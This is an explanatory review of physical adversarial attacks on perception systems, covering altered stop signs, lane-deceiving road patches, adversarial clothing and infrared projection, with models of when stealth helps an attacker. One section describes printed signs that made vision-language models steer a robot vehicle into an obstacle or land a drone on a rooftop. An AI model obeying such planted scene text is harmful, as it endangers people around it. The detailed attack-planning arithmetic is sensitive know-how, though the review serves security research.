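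Participants correctly expected the altered sign to be harder for AI. But Garcia and colleagues conclude that they overestimated how well AI would do, because the AI in the 2017 research had classified none of the altered signs correctly. That result comes from one classifier, while the survey asked about "current AI technology" in general. Other systems may read the same sign correctly, as several groups found when they tried similar signs on detectors. So it is fairer to say that participants were too confident about a system the attack was built to fool than that they were wrong about AI as a whole.

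People who knew more about AI also tended to trust it more. The knowledge questions covered topics such as where AI is used, and someone can know that a car uses AI to read signs without knowing how the AI can fail. Telling drivers more about what their car can do might therefore make them less watchful.

Zhang and colleagues found similar confidence in AI, with participants' average ratings staying above the midpoint of the scale for the altered pictures. Participants thought AI would do worse than people at recognising the altered stop sign, but they made no clear distinction between AI and people for the dirty road. The wording may partly explain the dirty-road result, because participants rated whether the picture showed lane lines "clearly" to them, but only whether AI would detect the lines, which is a lower standard. However, they were also more confident that AI would drive safely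 on the dirty road than past the altered sign, and that question was worded the same for people and AI.

This matters because the dirty road was the more dangerous of the two. Drivers know they can cross a dirty patch safely, and they seem to expect that the car can too. Some people trusted AI less after watching the crash, but drivers could be hurt if they had to learn the risk from a real one.

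When asked what would help them take over safely, 34 of the 43 people who saw the crash wanted some kind of alert. But the car can only raise an alert if its software detects a problem. When a lane detector mistakes a pattern for a lane, its confidence may be just as high as on a normal road.

### Saying "take over" and doing it

None of these five studies had participants drive a car or a simulator. Sato and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues collected participants' statements about taking over control, the light-stripe study recorded key presses, and Garcia and colleagues collected participants' beliefs.

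Drivers can take the wheel more or less often on the road than they say they would in a survey. Surveys would overstate takeovers because answering "yes" has no consequences, whereas a real driver who takes over at every odd patch loses the convenience of automation. But a real driver also feels the car begin to drift and fears a crash, so surveys might miss some takeovers.

People may also misjudge their own behaviour. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a third of participants said they would look at the car's screen for most of the drive, which would mean seeing little of the road. If real drivers look at the screen less than they say, they are less likely to notice altered camera images on it and more likely to notice a patch on a truck.

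Reaction times are another reason to measure behaviour. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 simulator experiment by Loeb, Belwadi and colleagues, in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the automated driving stopped working. The experiment involved no adversarial artifact, but it suggests that the 2.5-second reaction time from ordinary driving is too short for people who have been relying on automation. If so, some people who truthfully say they would take over would do so too late.

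### Attention and the cost of a better test

Like the detection tasks, all of these studies gave participants an easier visual task than driving. Participants watching a video can't study a single frame for as long as they like, but they still have nothing to do except watch. Real drivers also check mirrors, follow directions, talk to passengers and look at their phones, and their attention can wander during long stretches of uneventful automated driving. Surveys can't measure how many more artifacts drivers would miss as a result.

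People can miss details even when they have nothing else to do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, six of the 43 participants who watched the crash failed an attention check that asked for the truck's colours. The researchers kept these participants' answers because their descriptions of the video looked reasonable.

A driving simulator, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for future work, could measure noticing, suspicion and action separately. Participants would drive with the automation switched on while doing a second task, such as following a conversation. The simulator would record where they looked, when they touched the wheel or brake, and whether they did so in time. Afterwards, researchers would ask first what participants remembered seeing, then what they thought it was, and finally whether they had suspected an attack, because mentioning an attack earlier would suggest answers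 to the other questions.

Other participants would drive the same route with a plain road patch, ordinary graffiti or nothing unusual. Each version would need different drivers, because someone who has just crashed on a strange patch will watch for the next one. Researchers would need about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in takeovers from 10% to 20%. An online survey can show the same person dozens of pictures in ten minutes, which helps to explain why so much of the evidence comes from people who were not driving.

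## How stealth trades against attack strength

An attacker can make an artifact less noticeable by restricting its colours, shape or size, but each restriction leaves fewer patterns to choose from. Let F be the full set of printable patterns, R the smaller set that obeys the restriction, and S(p) how well pattern p fools the network. Since every pattern in R is also in F:

max S(p) over R ≤ max S(p) over F

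The two sides are equal if the strongest pattern happens to obey the restriction. Otherwise the restriction costs some strength.

The same argument applies to size, because a large patch can imitate a small one if its outer part matches the surrounding cloth. The best large patch is therefore at least as strong as the best small one. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this in *DAP* with patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv3-tiny. They measured average precision (AP), which summarises how completely and accurately a detector finds people, so a lower AP means a stronger attack. When they enlarged the patch from 0.3 to 0.4 of the size of the box around a person, AP fell from 59.0% to 37.2%.

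### Why results can improve on both counts

The inequality compares the best possible patterns, which attack software rarely finds. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses patches of 300 by 300 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only ten colours, there would be 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. The paper's settings imply that the software makes about 23,100 small adjustments to a single starting pattern, so it tries almost none of the possibilities. A good search of the smaller set can therefore find a stronger pattern than a poor search of the larger one.

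Liu and colleagues improved the search for a patch without relaxing the limit on its colours. They grouped the colours in a picture of the surroundings into a few typical ones and let the patch use only those. They also made a "teacher" patch with no colour limit. When designing the restricted patch, they added a penalty if the detector's internal response to it differed from its response to the teacher patch.

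On YOLOv2, the detector the patches were designed to fool, a patch restricted to environment colours reduced average precision (AP) to 28.9% without a teacher and 21.5% with one. A plain grey square gave 68.5%. Both restricted patches drew on the same kind of colour set, so the improvement with a teacher came from a better search.

Liu and colleagues report a gain of more than 20% on YOLOv2 and on detectors the software had no access to. The gain, measured as a relative fall in AP, was 26% on YOLOv2 but averaged 18% across the other three detectors. Their results table leaves out the teacher patch, so readers cannot calculate how much the colour limit weakened the attack in the first place.

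No participants rated these patches. Liu and colleagues treat the restricted colours as stealthy and judge by eye that the prints blend in. But the same greens and greys could form a soft blur or a sharp chequerboard, so the teacher could have made the patch more noticeable without adding a colour.

A result in *DAP* seems to contradict the inequality. On YOLOv3-tiny, its patch, which resembles a picture of a dog, lowered AP to 6.5%, while the 2019 person-hiding patch, which has no naturalness restriction, lowered it to 8.7%. When Guesmi and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps the patch close to the picture, AP fell further, to 2.5%. The naturalness restriction therefore weakened their attack somewhat, and the 2019 patch was weaker for other reasons.

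Size may be one reason. The 6.5% matches the result for the largest patch in the paper's size test, and the next size down gave 15.4%. However, the paper also reports the same two figures as results without and with simulated creases in the cloth, so it is unclear whether size or creases made the difference.

### One weight, one curve

Attack software usually pursues both aims by minimising a weighted sum:

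Loss(p) = attack loss(p) + λ · naturalness penalty(p)

The attack loss is low when the pattern fools the network, and the penalty is low when the pattern looks natural according to some formula. The weight λ sets how much each counts relative to the other. Running the software with different values of λ produces different patterns, and plotting their attack strength against their naturalness gives a trade-off curve.

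If the software always found the best pattern, a higher weight could never make the result stronger. Suppose that the best pattern has attack loss a₁ and penalty n₁ at weight λ₁, and a₂ and n₂ at a higher weight λ₂. Each is the best at its own weight, so:

a₁ + λ₁n₁ ≤ a₂ + λ₁n₂

a₂ + λ₂n₂ ≤ a₁ + λ₂n₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(n₂ − n₁) ≤ 0, so n₂ cannot exceed n₁. Then, by the first line, a₂ is at least as large as a₁. Measured curves can deviate from this ordering because the software may stop at a poor pattern at one weight and not at another.

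Guesmi and colleagues gave the attack loss a weight of 1, similarity to the chosen picture 4, and smoothness 0.5. In other tests, the patch was strongest without the similarity term, but it turned into conspicuous noise. When they removed the attack term instead, the patch closely resembled the picture and had no noticeable effect on the detector. They measured attack strength numerically but judged the patches' appearance by eye.

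In tests of the approach behind NAP, raising the limit on the numbers fed into its generative network from 1 to 100 reduced AP on YOLOv3-tiny from 23.4% to 13.2%, but the patches began to look unrealistic. Here a hard limit, rather than a weight, controls the trade-off between realism and attack strength.

Many papers publish a result for only one weight. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses a smoothness weight of 2.5 because, in preliminary tests, the patches looked less unnatural and still worked well. *The Outline of Deception* raises the weight on texture during training as the patch's colours approach those of the sign. The stated reason is that a strong texture penalty at the start would hold back the attack, while a weak one at the end would leave the patch visible. This schedule may improve the search, but each run still ends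 at one point on the trade-off curve.

Weights from different papers are not comparable because each formula has its own units. A curve shows what people think of the patterns only if people rate them, as they did when Li and colleagues tried several weights for their rating predictor, DPA.

### Four attacks on two measures

The table shows four hypothetical attacks, with naturalness as the average of people's ratings from 1 to 5.

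| Attack | Success rate | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.5 |
| B | 70% | 2.1 |
| C | 60% | 1.9 |
| D | 40% | 3.5 |

B is stronger and more natural than C, so an attacker who cares about these two measures has no reason to choose C. A, B and D form the Pareto front, meaning that no attack in the table beats any of them on both measures.

A weighted sum can miss part of the front. Suppose software maximises success plus w times naturalness, with success written as a fraction. A outscores B when w is below 0.33, and D outscores B when w is above 0.21. These ranges cover every weight, so the software never selects B, even though B might suit an attacker who needs 70% success. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which studies how far images can change without changing a network's response, avoids weights by sorting 50 candidates at a time into Pareto fronts.

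Publishing one point per method can mislead readers. If A comes from an old method and D from a new one, a paper could truthfully report that the new method's artifact looks far more natural. But the old method may have used a low weight. If a higher weight gave it 40% success and a rating of 3.8, it would be the better method at that strength. A careless researcher could also run a rival method at the setting that produces C when another setting would produce B.

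The remedy is to run every method at several weights, have the same people rate all the results, and compare the curves of naturalness against success rate. Li and colleagues point out that tuning different attacks to exactly the same strength takes a lot of computation, and that some older attacks may never reach the strength of newer ones. With curves, researchers can estimate naturalness at a shared success rate by interpolating between measured points, and they can see the limits of each method's success rate.

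### The same cars from different views

The supplement to the 2023 PAN study plots attack success against naturalness for the simulated cars. Naturalness is the average rating from the study's human participants, and success is measured against ResNet152, a classifier not used to design the attacks. Each line joins the results for one kind of car as one viewing condition changes, such as distance (5, 8 and 10 metres).

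Li and colleagues found that more successful attacks generally looked less natural, though some settings improved both success and naturalness. Viewing angle seems to have mattered most for success, since the success axis extends to about 80% in the plots for direction and height, compared with 40% for distance and 30% for light.

Each of these lines follows one pattern as the view changes, whereas the curve traced by changing a weight runs through different patterns. The argument about restricted sets compares patterns under the same conditions, so a viewing condition that improves both stealth and attack strength does not contradict it. Such conditions matter to a defender, because an attacker who can choose where a car will be seen might improve both.

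The plots include both unaltered cars and cars with harmless paintwork, which helps separate the effect of an attack from the effects of the view and the decoration. In the accuracy test of the recreated attacks, harmless paintwork lowered a network's accuracy by about 11 points, to 66.8%, so paint alone may account for part of each attack's apparent strength.

That accuracy test and the ratings together give an example of a Pareto front. MeshAdv had the highest naturalness rating of the five attacks and reduced the network's accuracy to 38.3%, lower than CAMOU, UPC or AdvCam did, so it beat all three on both measures. DAS reduced accuracy further, to 35.9%, but looked less natural, so only MeshAdv and DAS are on the front. The accuracy test may not have used the images that people rated. Each attack also appears at only one setting, and a different weight could put AdvCam or UPC on the front.

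### Making the natural set larger

In *Diff-NAT* (2026), Yan and colleagues divide earlier patches that were meant to look natural into three groups and argue that each restricts the search in a different way. LAP keeps to a fixed style, such as a cartoon. UPC and DAP stay close to one chosen picture. NAP and the patches by Lin and colleagues use a generative network but keep to one subject, such as dogs.

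Their own method lets the patch's subject change, which allows a larger set of patterns. It gives a diffusion model the text "A high quality image of a dog", then alternates between adjusting the numbers that represent "dog" and adjusting the noise that the model starts from, within limits meant to keep the picture realistic. On YOLOv3, AP was 56.5% when the method adjusted only the noise, 33.0% when it adjusted only the text, and 22.9% when it adjusted both.

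Yan and colleagues leave the unrestricted 2019 patch out of their main results table, but Guesmi and colleagues tested it on the same collection of photographs. In the table here, the *Diff-NAT* figures come from Yan and colleagues and the rest from Guesmi and colleagues. Each column gives the AP of the detector that the patch was designed to fool.

| Detector | 2019 patch | NAP | DAP | *Diff-NAT* |
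|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.1% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 4.4% |
| YOLOv3 | 22.5% | 34.9% | 32.6% | 22.9% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7% | 10.0% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.9% | 22.6% | 24.7% | 13.7% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.3% | 8.7% | 17.0% | 9.6% |

NAP was between 1 and 12 points weaker than the 2019 patch. *Diff-NAT* was within about 2 points of the 2019 patch on three detectors, 6 points weaker on YOLOv4-tiny and 3 points stronger on YOLOv3-tiny. Making a patch look natural apparently weakens it less than it used to, though a better search might also produce a stronger unrestricted patch. On YOLOv3-tiny, for example, DAP without its similarity term beats *Diff-NAT*.

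Results are only roughly comparable across papers. For NAP on YOLOv4-tiny, Yan and colleagues list 23.7%, while Guesmi and colleagues list 8.7%. The newest detector in the table dates from 2020, so naturalness could reduce attack strength more or less against current ones. *Diff-NAT* also led less consistently on detectors other than the one each patch was designed to fool, where a rival did better in 11 of 30 comparisons.

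The choice of picture can matter as much as the choice of method. With the text fixed and a larger patch image, Yan and colleagues measured an AP of 24.2% for a dog, 25.4% for an astronaut on a horse, 53.9% for a cat and 60.1% for a field of sunflowers. For DAP on YOLOv3-tiny, the AP was 6.5% for a dog, 18.4% for a bicycle and 42.7% for a cat. If a paper shows only one picture per method, the differences it reports may therefore come from the pictures rather than the methods.

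*Diff-NAT* measured naturalness through a vote by 45 participants. The winning patch, designed for YOLOv3, was also the strongest that Yan and colleagues tested on that detector, so it beat the other natural-looking patches on both naturalness and attack strength. But the participants did not vote on the versions with fixed text, so the results show how much strength the larger set added, but not whether the patches became less natural as they drifted away from dogs.

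### Distance affects the person and the camera

An artifact looks smaller from farther away, to people and cameras alike. An object of width s at distance d spans a visual angle of:

θ = 2 · arctan(s / 2d)

The table applies this to a patch 30 cm wide. It assumes a camera that takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, and a detector that shrinks them to 416 pixels wide, the input width that Guesmi and colleagues used. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart.

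| Distance | Visual angle | Details a person can separate across the patch | Camera pixels | Detector pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.7° | About 103 | 50 | 11 |
| 50 m | 0.34° | About 21 | 10 | 2 |

At 50 metres, the patch is harder to see for both people and this detector. It is only two pixels wide in the detector's input, while a person looking straight at it could still make out a coarse pattern. Moving away therefore makes the patch less noticeable to people but also weakens the attack. A detector that works on larger images would keep more of the pattern.

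Researchers can hide this link, even by accident, if they measure an attack's success close up and its visibility from far away. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes that whether the attack succeeds and whether people notice it are independent at each distance.

| Distance | Attack succeeds | People notice | Succeeds unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| 20 m | 60% | 45% | 33% |
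| 50 m | 10% | 15% | 8.5% |

If a paper reported 90% success and 15% noticing, readers might conclude that the attack succeeds unnoticed about 77% of the time. The true figure is at most 33% at any of these distances. It could be lower still for someone walking or driving towards the artifact, because they could notice it at any point on the way.

Some researchers already control the viewing position when they test attacks on a model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. If 16 of the 20 succeed, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so small differences between positions could be due to chance. *AdvScene* keeps one patch fixed and varies the view within a digital reconstruction of a real place. Researchers could show people the same views to measure how noticeable the patch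 is.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that the share of successful video frames is not a fair way to compare patches, because one video may contain more close, frontal views than another. The paper instead tests each patch on a screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting, using life-sized cardboard figures as targets. This makes the machine's results comparable, but a patch on a glowing screen is a poor guide to how noticeable a printed one would be.

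Both measures should also come from the same printed object, because printing changes colours and fine detail. Yan and colleagues calculated AP by adding patches to photographs digitally, and their participants voted on separate pictures of the patches. PAN's photographs of a toy car could provide both measures with little extra work, since people have already rated the printed patterns in them. Running a classifier on the same photographs would add a success rate to the naturalness rating for each print from each angle.

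## When an attacker needs stealth

Making an artifact less noticeable usually weakens it somewhat, so an attacker should do so only if stealth helps. Researchers disagree about how often stealth helps. The answer depends on the threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, can do and must avoid.

### Three positions

Li and colleagues say naturalness matters because people can easily spot and remove an attack that looks wrong. A sticker has to stay on a stop sign to do any harm, so one person who peels it off protects every car that comes later, even if most passers-by never notice it. That person can also give the sticker to the police, who then have a reason to check other signs nearby. But Li and colleagues state the claim about removal as a premise and give no figures for how often or how quickly people remove such attacks.

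*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argued in 2018 that researchers often impose stealth on attackers who don't need it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. A sign lying on the ground defeats the camera from any angle and in any light, and knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning. The paper found no compelling example of a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with a change people cannot distinguish from the original. It added that signs sometimes blow down or are never put up, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

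These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues are concerned with naturalness, while the 2018 paper mainly disputes the assumption that changes must be imperceptible. The paper accepts that some attackers need an input that looks "non-suspicious", and that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny. Both sides could agree that ordinary-looking stickers are better for an attacker than strange ones, but they would still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the effort when the attacker could use a bag instead.

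On a third view, an attack is stealthy enough if nobody with the power to intervene does so in time. A pedestrian who finds a sign bizarre and walks on doesn't hinder the attacker, and neither does a driver who reacts too late to the road patch that Sato and colleagues tested. Sometimes people can still intervene in time long after the event. For example, the 2018 paper discusses number plates designed to make traffic cameras misread them. The attacker may gain nothing from the misreading if a person reviews the photographs or a wrongly ticketed driver goes to court.

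The third view explains when each of the other two is right, but it is harder to test because researchers have to know who is present, what those people can do and how long they have.

### A covered sign and an altered one

An attacker has good reason to alter a stop sign subtly rather than knock it down or cover it. A bag over the sign endangers human drivers too, prompts complaints from people who know the junction, and gives a road crew an obvious fault to fix. If people can still read an altered sign, they may not realise that the machine has failed, especially if, as the survey by Garcia and colleagues suggests, they expect the car to recognise it as well.

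This reply applies best to attackers who want the damage to continue, or who want to affect automated cars but not other traffic. It applies less to an attacker who wants a single crash, because the bag only has to stay on until the first car arrives. It also assumes that people deal with a covered sign sooner than one with stickers, which is plausible but needs evidence.

Knocking down a sign also can only cause a car to miss the sign, so an attacker who wants the car to read a 20 limit as 80 needs another method. Covering the sign with a picture of an 80 sign might work, but it would mislead human drivers too, and local people would probably notice.

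### Counting successes before removal

A simple model shows what stealth is worth. Suppose that v target vehicles pass an artifact each hour, the attack succeeds on a share p of them, and people remove such artifacts at an average rate of r per hour. The artifact stays up for 1/r hours on average, so:

Expected successes = v × p / r

| | Conspicuous artifact | Subtle artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Target passes per hour (v) | 20 | 20 |
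| Success rate (p) | 90% | 50% |
| Removal rate per hour (r) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average time in place | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Expected successes | 36 | 200 |

The numbers are illustrative. Researchers have measured success rates, mostly on research models under test conditions. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people remove adversarial artifacts, or counted how many vulnerable vehicles pass a particular sign. In this model, stealth helps the attacker if it reduces the removal rate by a larger factor than it reduces the success rate. With these numbers, it cuts the removal rate to a tenth and the success rate to a little over half.

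An attacker may not care about the total, however. The chance of at least one success before removal is:

P(at least one) = vp / (vp + r)

This gives 97.3% for the conspicuous artifact and 99.5% for the subtle one. Stealth adds almost nothing here because a target passes every three minutes, so the first success usually comes long before anyone removes the artifact.

If the attacker is after one particular vehicle, which passes T hours after the artifact goes up, the chance of success is:

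P(hits that vehicle) = p × e^(−rT)

If the vehicle passes after ten minutes, the conspicuous artifact has an 83% chance of success, compared with 50% for the stealthier one. After ten hours, the chances are 0.6% and 30%. They are equal at about 1.3 hours. Stealth is therefore worth more to an attacker who has to install the artifact well in advance.

The model so far assumes that successes don't lead to removal, but a crash brings the police, and people may complain about cars that keep running a stop sign. If a share c of the successes leads someone to find and remove the artifact, the formula becomes:

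Expected successes = vp / (r + cvp)

With c at 10%, the conspicuous artifact has 7.8 expected successes and the subtle one 9.5. The subtle artifact's lead has shrunk from more than five to one to about 20%, because most removals are now prompted by the harm rather than by the artifact's appearance. A subtle appearance matters more if the failures resemble ordinary software faults that nobody traces back to the sign.

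A constant removal rate is also a simplification. Road crews mostly work by day, and a neighbour who ignored a sticker in the first week will probably ignore it in the second. With a road authority's permission, researchers could test Li and colleagues' claim by putting harmless stickers of different designs on signs and recording how long each one lasts.

### Success rates on commercial cars

Success rates of 90% and 50% look optimistic for most cars on the road. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. The changes were tailored to speed limit signs so that people would notice them less. The paper described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

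Attacks did much worse in later tests on more vehicles. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four vehicle models from best-selling US brands. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. The tests covered 30 combinations of sign, attack method, vehicle and the research model used to design the attack, and 28 of them had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Since 6.67% is two in 30, the other two must have worked every time.

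An attack may therefore nearly always work on one vehicle model and never work on another. An attacker who doesn't know which cars will pass can't assume that a published success rate applies to traffic as a whole.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is memory. Once a commercial system has detected a sign, it commonly remembers the sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a car see a false sign, it only has to succeed once. If there are n such moments and the attack has an independent chance p at each:

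P(hides the sign) = pⁿ

P(shows a false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten moments, a 90% chance at each one gives a 35% chance of hiding the sign, and a 50% chance gives only 0.1%. With these success rates, the removal model gives about 14 expected successes for the conspicuous artifact and 0.4 for the subtle one, which reverses the earlier ranking. For a false sign, both artifacts succeed on nearly every vehicle, so the conspicuous one has about 40 successes and the subtle one about 400. Making an artifact subtle may therefore weaken it too much to hide a sign, but leaves it easily strong enough to show a false one.

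The real drop should be less severe, since an attack that works in one frame usually works in the next, but the drop can still be large. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks had success rates of roughly 50% to 90% on older measures but 6.6% or less when the researchers took memory into account.

### Signs that anyone can read

Some newer attacks use plain words. Large vision-language models take in images and text and answer in text. Researchers have begun to use them to choose actions for robots and vehicles. In *CHAI* (2025, revised 2026), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed printed instructions where a vehicle's camera would see them. The model read the words as part of the scene and often followed them.

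In a physical test, a small robot vehicle faced an obstacle and should have stopped. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with one beside it. For InternVL, an openly available model, the figure rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the obstacle and 42.1% with one beside it. In one case, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its written explanation but still took the sign to mean it was safe to move forward. Newer models may respond differently.

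People can see such a sign and read the same words as the machine. The machine's error is to then treat those words as an order. Stealth here depends mostly on whether the sign makes people suspicious. They might take a card marked "Proceed" for a leftover from roadworks, or find it odd enough to report.

Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that English-speaking bystanders can read and flag an English sign, so they also tried Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. The model followed those signs too. They argue that people who do not speak the language may not understand the sign. But people can notice a sign they don't understand, and one in an unfamiliar language could be more conspicuous than one in English. A better test would mix the signs with ordinary temporary notices and ask passers-by what each was for.

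Two of their other examples show how much the need for stealth depends on the observer. In a simulator, a sign reading "Safe to land" on a cluttered rooftop diverted a drone there in 92% of runs. An attacker who owns the roof has little reason to care how the sign looks from the street. In the other example, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car led a tracking system to identify it as a police car. People might well make the same mistake, so this is closer to ordinary forgery than to an attack that fools only machines.

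The attacker can also choose when to remove the message. Burbano and colleagues' threat model includes a display that the attacker clears afterwards to destroy the evidence. Even at the conspicuous artifact's removal rate of 0.5 per hour, a message meant to be shown for 30 seconds has a 99.6% chance of staying up that long. Someone holding up a sign can remove it just as quickly, but witnesses and the vehicle's cameras may record their face.

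### Vehicles with no supervising driver

In a driverless vehicle, nobody is responsible for watching the road and taking over. Passengers may be looking at their phones and may have no safe way to steer or brake. An attacker therefore has less need to hide the artifact from passengers, although pedestrians and road crews can still remove it. During the drive, most of the protection has to come from the vehicle's other systems.

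*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports industry responses to the signs that Burbano and colleagues tested. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, said the signs would be a concern only if one vision-based model did all the sensing and control. Its own system combines several models with safety rules. It also uses maps built from other vehicles' data, so it can give less weight to a new sign that other traffic has not obeyed. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models had not yet been used on their own to control a production car.

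Those statements date from February 2026 and come from companies with an interest in reassuring the public. If the map check works as described, however, making a sign look natural would not help an attacker get past it, because a sign in a new place would still conflict with the map and with how other drivers behave. Ismail describes a worst case in which a sign sends robotaxis the wrong way down a one-way street, but does not report that this has happened.

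### A gate with a guard

When face recognition is used at an entrance, an attacker's need for stealth depends on whether guards are present. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes a site where cameras look for people on a banned list. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. An attacker can therefore use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. If several banned people are working together and only one has to get in, they can send whoever is easiest to disguise. If there were no guards, the disguise would not need to look realistic.

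The problem is harder at a gate that admits only people on an approved list, because the attacker has to pass as one of them. If the attacker fools the system with patterned spectacles, it may show the guard a photograph of the person it matched, and the guard could notice that the faces differ. The 2018 paper argues that an attacker would prefer a realistic prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the system and the guard.

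If the machine accepts the attacker with probability p and the guard then stops them with probability g, the chance of getting in is:

P(gets in) = p × (1 − g)

Suppose that spectacles fool the machine 90% of the time but the guard stops half of the people wearing them, while a prosthetic disguise fools the machine 60% of the time and the guard stops only 10% of wearers. The attacker would then get in 45% of the time with the spectacles and 54% with the disguise. Without a guard, the spectacles would be better. These figures are invented. Sharif and colleagues asked participants whether spectacle frames were real, which does not measure how often a guard would stop the wearer.

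### A person in a crowd

Someone who wears an adversarial shirt to hide from a person detector takes the shirt with them when they leave, so there is no removal rate to measure. People nearby may think the shirt is ugly but have little reason to act, while security staff watching a monitor have both a reason and the means.

If nobody watches the video live, a conspicuous shirt poses little risk to the wearer at the time. The risk may be greater later, since witnesses will remember the shirt and investigators can look for it in the recordings. If staff are watching, the shirt could make its wearer the easiest person in the crowd to follow by eye, even if the software fails to detect them. The best benign control is the clothing other people in the same crowd are wearing.

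### Wearers who want to avoid surveillance

Some people wear these artifacts to protect themselves, such as protesters or dissidents who fear that a government will identify them. They could wear a mask instead, which is their equivalent of putting a bag over the sign. Where the police stop people with covered faces, though, adversarial clothing has an advantage if it looks ordinary enough that the police don't suspect the wearer of avoiding the cameras.

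A single failure can be enough to identify someone wearing an adversarial garment, whereas a road attacker may need only one success. If a garment has a 90% chance of fooling each camera and the cameras are independent, its wearer has only a 12% chance of getting past 20 of them. The real figure could be higher, because a garment that fools one camera may fool others running the same software.

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*. One paper did not state how many people tried the artifact. In the other six, one to ten people tried it, often the researchers or their colleagues. The press nonetheless celebrated an "invisibility cloak" and an "invisible mask", each physically tested on one person. Activists had also approached several of the reviewers about using such techniques in dangerous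 situations.

Small samples leave a lot of room for failure. If an artifact works for every one of n wearers, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five wearers this is 45%, and for ten it is 26%. Body shape, skin tone and the way a shirt hangs could affect the result, but Albert and colleagues found too little variety among the test wearers to tell whether they do. In 2026, researchers were still developing patches meant to hide people from detectors, so the concern remains relevant. Overstating how well a garment works, or how ordinary it looks, could lead someone to take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

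### Getting an artifact into place

People may notice an attacker installing an artifact even if it looks ordinary once in place. If 20 vehicles an hour pass a site at random, at least one will pass during a 30-second job about 15% of the time, and almost certainly during a 30-minute job. Drivers who see the work may think nothing of it, so stealth depends on whether it looks legitimate. Sato and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as a road worker and lays the patch late at night.

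*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* treats this as a serious weakness. It rates the dirty road patch as stealthy but impractical, because laying it means working in the road and breaking the law. It rates a patch on the back of a vehicle in front as practical, because the attacker never has to enter the road, but not stealthy, because other drivers can see it. It rates its own attack, which uses stripes of sunlight, as both stealthy and practical. The attack needs only a canopy or fence with openings, which the attacker can put up on private property beside the road.

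These ratings are the researchers' judgements. With the canopy on private property, nobody has to be seen on the road, but an investigator who works out where the stripes come from will also find the address. The paper's user study tested whether viewers noticed the stripes, not what neighbours thought of the canopy. The paper calls the attack legal in one place and a legal grey zone in another. Deliberately causing a crash would presumably be a crime wherever the canopy stood, so the canopy's main advantage is that its owner can claim it was only for shade.

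The method also limits when the attack works. By the paper's calculation, a 5-metre canopy mounted 10 metres up casts a shadow about 15 metres long when the sun is 45° above the horizon and about 62 metres at 10°. The stripes move with the sun and disappear under cloud. A crew would find nothing on the road to remove, but the removal model counts only vehicles that pass at the right time as targets.

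### Light that a camera records and people do not see

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of human vision. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs. The attack had success rates of up to 100% in some physical tests, which included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They report that the equipment costs under $50, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for an infrared projector. The device takes tens of seconds to set up and is small enough to hide beside the road. Unlike a sticker, the pattern leaves no mark when the attacker switches it off.

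Such an attack can be almost literally invisible. People looking at the sign should see no change, but strong near-infrared lamps can give off a faint red glow, so a quick test with viewers in the dark would still be worthwhile. The device itself is visible. Zimmer and colleagues compare it with bulkier equipment from earlier research, which supports a claim that it is easier to hide but doesn't measure how often people would find it.

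In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a small spinning infrared display in front of traffic signs. The attacker can switch its lights on remotely for a chosen vehicle and doesn't have to stay nearby. With a 30 cm wide display in front of a stop sign, one network misclassified at least 99.7% of video frames at distances of 5 to 20 metres, and another misclassified between 41% and 100%. With the lights off and the display still spinning, both networks classified every frame correctly. The sign therefore works normally for other traffic, which gives people fewer failures to investigate.

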